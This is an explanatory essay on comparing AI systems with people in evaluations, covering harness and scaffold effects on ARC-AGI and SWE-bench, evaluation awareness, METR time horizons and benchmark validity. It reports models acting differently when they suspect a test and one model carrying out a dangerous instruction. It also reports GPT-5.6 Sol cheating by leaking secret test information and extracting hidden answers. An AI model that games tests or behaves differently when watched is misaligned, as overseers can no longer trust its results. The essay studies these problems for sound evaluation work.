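Firestone's three rules come from studies of image-recognition programs, which are older and narrower than current language models:

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a photo of a cat can make a program call it a dog, though people see no difference. But the program reads exact pixel values, while people look at a screen through imperfect eyes. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several programs. Changes that still fooled the programs added doglike features that people could see, and people who glimpsed the pictures called them dogs too.
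- **Give people machine limits.** Programs confidently label some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". Nobody would say that unprompted, but the programs must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each test-taker.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photo until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. The programs' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which researchers had selected by testing people. Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing the programs instead, and the programs' accuracy then collapsed in the same way.

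If people and programs see different patches, their scores have no shared items to link them, so a researcher can compare the shapes of the two curves but can't tell which group is better.

Some differences between people and AI systems remain even in a fair comparison. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition programs to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial. All nine stayed at or near chance. Firestone considers this a deep difference, partly because human limits cannot explain why people do better.

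### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. Researchers readily suspect that a model has succeeded without competence, but seldom that it has failed despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf call the unjustified use of human standards anthropocentric bias and describe two forms of it.

Auxiliary oversight means treating a failure as proof of a missing ability when some other demand of the test may have caused it. An evaluator would make this mistake if she concluded that GPT-4 could not count because it had trouble counting the letters in "raspberry". GPT-4 processes text as tokens, which may have obscured the spelling. She can check by putting spaces between the letters. If the model then counts correctly, its trouble was with spelling. The original failure still counts against the model if the test was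 meant to measure spelling.

Millière and Rathkopf cite a grammar test in which Hu and Frank asked models which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences, without asking the question. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because the question requires a model to comment on grammar as well as follow it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with tests of whether a model understands that someone can hold a false belief. A model without instruction training may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still assign the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

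Limits on computation can also hide an ability. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Interference from memorised answers can hide an ability too. Nanda and colleagues trained a small model on clock-style arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. The model developed a general method, but its memorised answers kept spoiling its results on new problems until further training removed them.

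That last case shows the limits of the defence, because the small model had the competence but would still have given users wrong answers at that stage. Competence helps predict what a better prompt, more computation or more training could achieve, but someone deciding whether to use the model today needs to know how it performs under the conditions she will provide.

Mechanistic chauvinism, the other form of the bias, means refusing to credit a success because the method is not human. An example would be denying that the rotation model can do algebra because no student works that way. Millière and Rathkopf would credit any method that carries over to new problems, which the recall model's method does not.

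Evaluators can also exaggerate what people can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's mistakes as slips. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers scrutinise the machine's performance but rarely question how the human equivalent was chosen and scored.

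### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals players must discover without instructions. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

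| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score from each column. At the same effort setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points.

An experiment on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helps explain the gap. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed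 long conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

These results are good evidence that Astra's lower score came largely from losing track of what it had worked out. Extra thinking does not explain the higher score, because Astra scored more in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting. But ARC Prize changed both memory features together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. A near-perfect score also does not show that Astra would handle open-ended work as well. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and goals, and that it is not claiming Astra is an AGI.

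The difference between the columns does not show progress over time either. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made this mistake too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison.

Which score is better depends on whether the construct includes keeping good notes. ARC Prize says the benchmark tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Note-keeping is not on that list, so the Standard harness arguably adds a demand outside the construct. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to cope with a minimal interface, and that giving every model the same interface keeps the comparison fair. It now publishes both results.

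### Equal conditions for people

About 500 members of the public played the games to set the human baseline. They received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. At roughly nine games a session, they had about ten minutes per game. They had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, which Astra could do only in the Provider Adapter. Following Firestone's second rule, a researcher could test people under the conditions of the Standard harness by having a new player take over after every move, with only the previous players' notes and a record of their moves, and the human baseline would probably get worse.

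Human scores need the same care. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, and it sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among only the players who completed it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both figures can be right, since a game can be solvable without most people solving it efficiently. But putting a model's score beside "humans: 100%" compares one test-taker's result with what people can achieve collectively. OpenAI's 48% is not a substitute baseline for the table, because OpenAI is an interested party and its estimate covers the public games, while Astra's scores come from a separate, semi-private set.

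People and models can also receive unequal instructions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received no examples. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The examples made the comparison fairer by giving the models roughly the orientation that the people had received.

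### Scaffolds, settings and faults

Researchers often call a harness a scaffold when it runs a model through a long task. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, needs one because the model has to explore the code, edit it and pass tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold shifted results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* interprets these figures as percentage points. If that is correct, a 15-point difference equals 75 of the 500 problems.

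Those are the largest differences Epoch AI found, so they are not typical of a change of scaffold. Still, a ten-point lead between two models tested in different scaffolds could come entirely from the scaffolds. The differences cannot show which scaffold reveals a model's real ability. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products, such as Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do. Building a separate scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffolds to the benchmark.

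A change of scaffold can also look like progress. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, computing environments and token limits and retested key models. The same models scored significantly higher, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, so the page's main chart leaves out the older results. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Some score differences between testing conditions are due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The standard error of a single 77% score on 198 questions is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points, so chance alone could produce a 6-point gap.

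Other differences in testing conditions are faults. Several companies host the same open-weight models, and some return empty or cut-off answers or refuse requests when busy. In an experiment comparing hosts, Epoch AI counted these errors as failed questions, which substantially lowered some hosts' scores. MiniMax, an AI developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own connection software and a standard one. A psychometrician would class such score differences as construct-irrelevant variance. These faults have no close equivalent in human exams, where answers are rarely lost before grading.

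### A model or a system?

If software can account for this much of a score, an evaluator has to decide whether the test measures the model or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system because companies often do not disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may not be separable, and a result for the model alone would not represent the product that people use. They add that the human brain has modules too. They concede that the same model then becomes more or less intelligent depending on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

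The calculator comparison fits some tools better than others. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find paths, then another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had nothing similar. Still, a person who builds a calculator shows more ability than one who is handed it, so tools that Astra wrote during the game are better evidence about Astra than tools an engineer designed for it beforehand. TNW reports that with an Nvidia harness, another model, Claude Opus 5, went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. Much of that gain may be due to Nvidia's engineers.

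The assembled system's 99.9% score may be the relevant one for users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, because OpenAI says both already retain reasoning and condense long conversations. TNW objects that the score belongs to a system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. That objection holds for developers who connect to Astra without those features, who should expect something closer to the Standard result. Both groups can use ARC Prize's table because it lists the harness and effort setting with each score.

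### When the test-taker recognises the test

Awareness of a test matters most when a score is meant to show what a test-taker tends to do. A driving test can show whether someone can drive safely even though she knows the examiner is watching, but it is poor evidence of how fast she drives alone.

Psychologists have long faced this problem with personality questionnaires. Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of, and faking is doing so deliberately, as some job applicants do. Some questionnaires include statements describing admirable behavior that is rarely true of anyone, such as "I am always polite to disagreeable people." Someone who agrees with many of these statements has probably made herself look better in her other answers too.

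Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that it can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. In human testing, social desirability bias has a more predictable direction, since people seldom try to look worse than they are unless they have something to gain.

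One way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Leading models answer well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). A model that can answer this question may not raise it unprompted during a task, so researchers also have a second model search the first one's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. When AI developers release a model, they typically report how often it makes such remarks. These rates may be unreliable, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. In Anthropic's hint experiments, models usually did not mention the hint that had changed their answer.

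Recent studies differ widely in how often they find signs that models suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, from single questions to step-by-step control of a simulated robot. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the text suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of the single-question episodes and 6% of the robot-control ones. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries contained no sign of suspicion, and OpenAI's models showed their reasoning too rarely to judge. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), which tested whether AI agents consider animal welfare when booking trips, found no sign of evaluation awareness in 3,120 transcripts from ten models. Its only judge was a small model instructed to flag only clear evidence. The two studies used different tasks, models and judging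 rules, so their results do not conflict, but neither gives a general rate.

In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a test and 39% of those where it did not. If its reasoning mentioned a test in a fifth of episodes, the measured rate would be 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 39 = 36%, slightly below the 39% expected from a model that never suspected a test. If it did so in half of them, the rate would be about 32%. The size of the error therefore depends on how often the model recognises a test, whether or not it says so.

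This calculation assumes that the suspicion caused the safer behaviour, which the comparison cannot establish. The most obviously staged scenarios may also be the most obviously hazardous, and the model might have refused those anyway. *SayDo* describes an episode in which the model noted in its reasoning that the "correct" response in a simulated test might be to refuse, then carried out the dangerous instruction.

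Experiments that directly alter a model's reasoning give mixed results. Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested and found that the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A high rate of recognition therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's scores are wrong.

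When a model recognises that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Adding questions or repeating runs won't fix this, because the model could recognise those as tests too. An evaluator who sees a new model only before its release also has no record of ordinary use to check the scores against. A 2026 Anthropic document, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

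## Task difficulty when people and AI systems find different things hard

Even if a model behaves in a test as it would anywhere else, its score is hard to interpret without knowing which questions it got right. With people, the total usually gives a good idea of which questions those were. A pupil who can divide fractions can almost certainly add whole numbers, so a teacher who sees her solve the hard problems doesn't need to set the easy ones.

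In the 1940s the social scientist Louis Guttman described an ideal test on which everyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. If such a test has five items, a score of 3 means the test-taker passed the three easiest. If the items had no common order of difficulty, ten different sets of three items could produce that score. Real tests fall between these two cases, because someone who passes a hard item will probably, but not certainly, pass an easier one.

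People who can answer hard questions can usually answer easier ones, and test-makers use this pattern to save time. On the digital SAT, students who do well in the first half of a section get a harder second half and skip the easier questions. A language model that passed the harder half would get credit for those easier questions too, even though it might fail them.

### Moravec's observation and difficulty concordance

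In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He argued that people find seeing and moving effortless because evolution has refined these skills in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. If he was right, the effort a person feels is a poor guide to how much computation a task needs. However, Moravec's examples were striking, and people remember such examples better than the many tasks that are easy, or hard, for both people and computers.

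In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared how hard people expected questions to be with how often models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families got them wrong. They called the agreement between the two "difficulty concordance". They found some concordance on average, since the models made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be harder. But the larger models, which developers had also tuned with human feedback, still made mistakes on easy questions, and the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for a user to rely on the answers. The tuned models also declined fewer questions, instead giving plausible wrong answers that often fooled the people checking them.

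GPT-4 was the most capable model in that study. Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are not necessarily on the questions people find hard. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a 15-question test on subtracting fractions that 536 middle-school students had taken. They told Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, to predict a typical student's answers. Question difficulty in the model's answers had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with difficulty for the students. When the prompt also stated which of five skills the student had mastered, the correlation rose to 0.86 or more, depending on how the researchers chose the skill profiles.

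The figure of 0.24 is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from only 15 questions and a strong model gets too few of them wrong to rank them well by difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also cite a study of another test in which the much older GPT-3.5 ranked the questions in nearly the same order as students did (0.87). So the mismatch varies with the test and the model, as the near-zero correlation on the chemistry test also suggests, and a more capable model will not necessarily match people better.

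### ARC-AGI-2, a gap that closed

Some benchmark designers deliberately look for mismatches between what people find hard and what AI systems find hard. Burnell and colleagues want tasks of varied difficulty partly because some that people find easy are hard for AI. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, a model that fails a task people find easy lacks something that the specialist knowledge useful on exams cannot replace.

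ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses coloured grids like the original but needs more steps of reasoning. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark's successor. They averaged 60% and took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with about 30 on the original. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists a best model score of 3.0% in May 2025, from OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting, which got 53% on the original puzzles. The paper treats anything below 5% as noise, so the launch scores were in effect zero.

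By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 95.0%. The figure is the company's own, but it is well above the human average even with a generous allowance for error. Anyone who concluded from the launch scores that language models could not do this kind of reasoning was wrong within a year and a half.

The 95% score is much weaker evidence of general ability. Designers chose puzzles that people could solve and the models of the time could not, so the set was not a general sample of reasoning tasks. Once the puzzles were public, developers also knew which format to aim for. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) attributes the rise in scores on the original ARC to systems that spend more computation on each puzzle, proposing candidate answers, checking them and revising. The cost of a high score fell from about $4,500 a puzzle to $11.64 in one year. These methods may carry over to other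 problems, but a score on ARC-AGI-2 cannot be used to tell how far.

"Easy for people" is also a loose description of ARC-AGI-2. The designers removed puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. If ten people tried a puzzle that only one person in five can solve, at least two would succeed about 62% of the time, and the puzzle would stay in the set. People averaged 60% and spent five minutes per puzzle, which suggests that many of the puzzles were moderately hard.

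*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports scores above 96% on the original ARC-AGI benchmark, lower scores on ARC-AGI-2, and 13% on ARC-AGI-3 in results from 2025. Each benchmark may have measured something narrower than its designers hoped, or models may have become more general while each new benchmark targets what they still cannot do. A designer who searches for tasks that people find easy and AI systems fail will keep finding them until none are left, so a new gap shows that at least one weakness remains but not how many. Failures on tasks that people find easy are therefore more informative than successes.

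### How METR measures a time horizon

Human difficulty can also serve as a unit of measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed to describe a model by the length of the tasks it can do, counted in the time that people need for them. Most of them work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The procedure has five steps:

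1. **Collect tasks.** The original suite had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes people three seconds. Another, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
2. **Time people on them.** METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another four, the length is two hours.
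3. **Run the model on each task,** usually about eight times, and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. **Fit a logistic curve** to the results, which gives the probability of success for any task length.
5. **Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.** This is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

The curve is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

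where t is the time people need, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is 50%.

This is the item response formula with two changes. Each model has its own slope, whereas in the usual version each item has one. The analyst also sets an item's difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time instead of estimating it from the answers. Kwa and colleagues point out that one model's horizon then does not depend on which other models took the test. But the method makes a strong assumption, because it in effect treats every task as an anchor item, meaning one that is equally hard for both groups. Psychometricians look for only a few such items.

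### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers determine the whole curve. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β × ln(289/27) must equal ln 4, with both times in minutes. This gives β = 1.386 / 2.371, or about 0.58. The formula then predicts success at any other length:

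| Time people need | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

With this slope, each doubling of the human time cuts the odds of success by about a third. The model should therefore fail one in five tasks that take a person just under half an hour, and still complete a third of those that take two working days (16 hours). A model with the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 72 minutes and complete 23% of the 16-hour tasks. Someone who wants reliable help with short jobs would prefer the second model, though both have the same 50% horizon.

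The estimate is also imprecise. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's developers writes in the note that they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes.

### Does human time put tasks in the right order?

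Over the whole suite, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of how hard it is for models. In the original paper, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success across tasks. But the tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, and almost any rough measure of complexity would distinguish choosing a file from a day of engineering.

Human completion time is much less useful for ranking how hard tasks of similar length are for an AI system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance of passing every task, six attempts at one task would all succeed only once in 64 times.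 Human time predicted roughly how many of these tasks GPT-5 would pass, but other factors determined which ones.

Part of the explanation is what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They scored tasks on 16 features that make work less tidy, such as a limited resource or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. They chose the features partly because they expected models to struggle with them, so the effect may be exaggerated. Messiness still affects what a horizon means, because tasks in the suite average 3.2 points, while they estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

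The kind of work matters even more. According to METR's note, time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes, which fits Moravec's observation that machines find perception and movement harder than abstract reasoning.

A time horizon also depends on whose completion times METR uses. In a small experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. It took maintainers under five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. Models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts at it. Overall, the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.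 METR therefore recommends interpreting a two-hour horizon as referring to tasks that take a newcomer two hours.

### Gaps in the human data

For many tasks, METR has only an estimate of how long people take. In the original suite, people had completed 148 of 169 tasks under timed conditions, and researchers estimated the times for the rest. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks, which matter most for current models. In its announcement of the larger suite, METR (2026) reported measuring human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

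Estimates of how long tasks take people can be far off. Annotators for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, judged that some would take an engineer who knew the code less than 15 minutes. METR gave four of these to contractors, who needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. METR (2026) calculates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the longest ones tend to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

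Another bias works in the opposite direction, because METR ignores failed human attempts. On the longest tasks, more than half of the attempts often failed. If the people who finished were the quick ones, the recorded times for these tasks are too short. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure too low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early, so it does not show that Opus 4.5 could handle tasks three times as long as professionals can.

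METR's suites also have few tasks of the lengths at which models are improving. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique, counts 14 tasks in the original suite between one and four hours, the range in which leading models improved during 2025. The larger suite has the same weakness at longer lengths, with no task over 30 hours. When METR left out its publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the tasks left out included a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

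### Mistakes on easy tasks

Poor difficulty concordance distorts horizon estimates. Models sometimes fail very short tasks, where the logistic curve predicts near-certain success. The fitting procedure heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

A developer who fixed a model's careless errors could see its best-known score, METR's 50% time horizon, go down. METR showed this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. When METR tried other reasonable curves, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35%. METR has not yet modelled a task's difficulty for AI separately from human time.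 One way to attempt this is to use demand scales, which rate a task by what it requires of any solver.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A logistic fit also needs a definition of success. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

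| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. At the long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months, that gap equals more than two years of progress.

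METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits the question of how often Sol does a task as instructed. This may understate what Sol can do, because a model that cheated might also have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with engineering work it avoided, much as the recall model gets credit for algebra. Excluding the attempts with cheating is similar to how METR treated the human contractors, whose screens it recorded and whose rule-breaking attempts it excluded. But this assumes the excluded attempts would have gone like the others, and it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

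METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It says the rate of cheating can depend on the prompts and task wording, so even the standard figure partly reflects how METR gave its instructions. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says the review concerned confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

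### The case for the measure

METR's note lists common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people. A horizon of X hours does not mean that a user can safely delegate every task shorter than X, because some jobs need success rates of 98% or more, and measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work AI can automate.

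The note still defends the measure as a way to track progress over years. Ordinary benchmarks soon become too easy, so no single one can usefully compare GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, with o3, which had one of 110 minutes. Over such a wide range, a factor-of-two error in any one model's horizon matters little. For example, Kwa and colleagues forecast when models will complete tasks that take people a month. That date would come 0.6 years later if every horizon were really half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were really twice as long. Errors also tend to affect all models together, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's measured horizon.

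This is a good argument for trusting the trend more than the individual values, but the trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With the larger suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the horizons of two older GPT-4 versions shrank by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's grew by 55%. An error that affects only long tasks would also bend the curve instead of shifting it. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has warned that consistently wrong guesses about long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

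Since May 2026, METR has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring beyond that requires longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues warn that timing people on them can be impractical. Realistic tasks of that length also tend to have success criteria too complex for software to check, so people would have to grade them by hand.

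## Whether benchmark scores agree with each other and predict real work

Grading very long tasks by hand is slow, so most people who choose an AI system still rely on ordinary benchmark scores. Evaluators can check those scores without looking inside the model by comparing them with scores on other benchmarks and with results on actual work.

### Convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence

Convergent evidence is a strong correlation between different tests of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation between tests of different constructs. Without discriminant evidence, a test of legal reasoning may be measuring something much broader. Criterion evidence shows that a score predicts an outcome outside the test, as when SAT scores predict college grades.

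In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed to collect convergent and discriminant evidence together, by measuring several traits with several methods. Suppose that 50 models take tests in mathematics and law, each once with multiple-choice questions and once with written answers. These are the (invented) correlations between their scores:

| | Maths, multiple choice | Maths, written | Law, multiple choice |
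|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths, written** | 0.45 | | |
| **Law, multiple choice** | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| **Law, written** | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The two maths tests correlate at 0.45 and the two law tests at 0.40, which is modest convergent evidence. But tests of different subjects in the same format correlate at 0.70 and 0.65, so skill with the format seems to affect scores more than knowledge of either subject. An evaluator who had given only the two multiple-choice tests might have concluded that one broad ability covers maths and law.

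The table doesn't show whether a model with a high law score writes memos that a law firm can use. Criterion evidence requires another measurement, such as the share of each model's memos that lawyers accept.

### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark authors collect evidence of this kind. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a language model cut the number to 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 that introduced a benchmark. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each one, covering the phenomenon it was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

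In the detailed figures, 78.2% of benchmark papers defined the phenomenon they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that specialists widely accept. These figures refine the finding that about half of benchmark papers give no clear definition. A contested definition is still useful, because readers can see from it which meaning of "reasoning", for example, the paper uses.

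The other main results concern evidence:

- Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about an invented conversation.
- 42.6% reused material from earlier benchmarks.
- 81.3% scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% gave some argument or evidence that the benchmark was valid. About a third compared it with benchmarks of similar phenomena (35.2%), with a human baseline (32.4%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%).

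These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was a moderate 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

Bean and colleagues turned the results into eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon and say what it leaves out.
2. Measure the phenomenon and nothing else, for example by testing separately whether a model can follow the answer format.
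3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range. Questions from AIME, a mathematics contest without calculators, have convenient numbers, so they cannot show how a model copes with awkward ones.
4. Report the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, by keeping some questions private.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons connected with the phenomenon.
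8. Justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

They applied the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and judged it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but were less satisfied with its use as evidence of logical reasoning. Models also did much worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data.

Most of the eight points concern how authors design and describe a benchmark. An author could follow them carefully and still build a test whose scores correlate with the wrong things, and only a comparison with other benchmarks would reveal the problem.

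### Fifty-six benchmarks side by side

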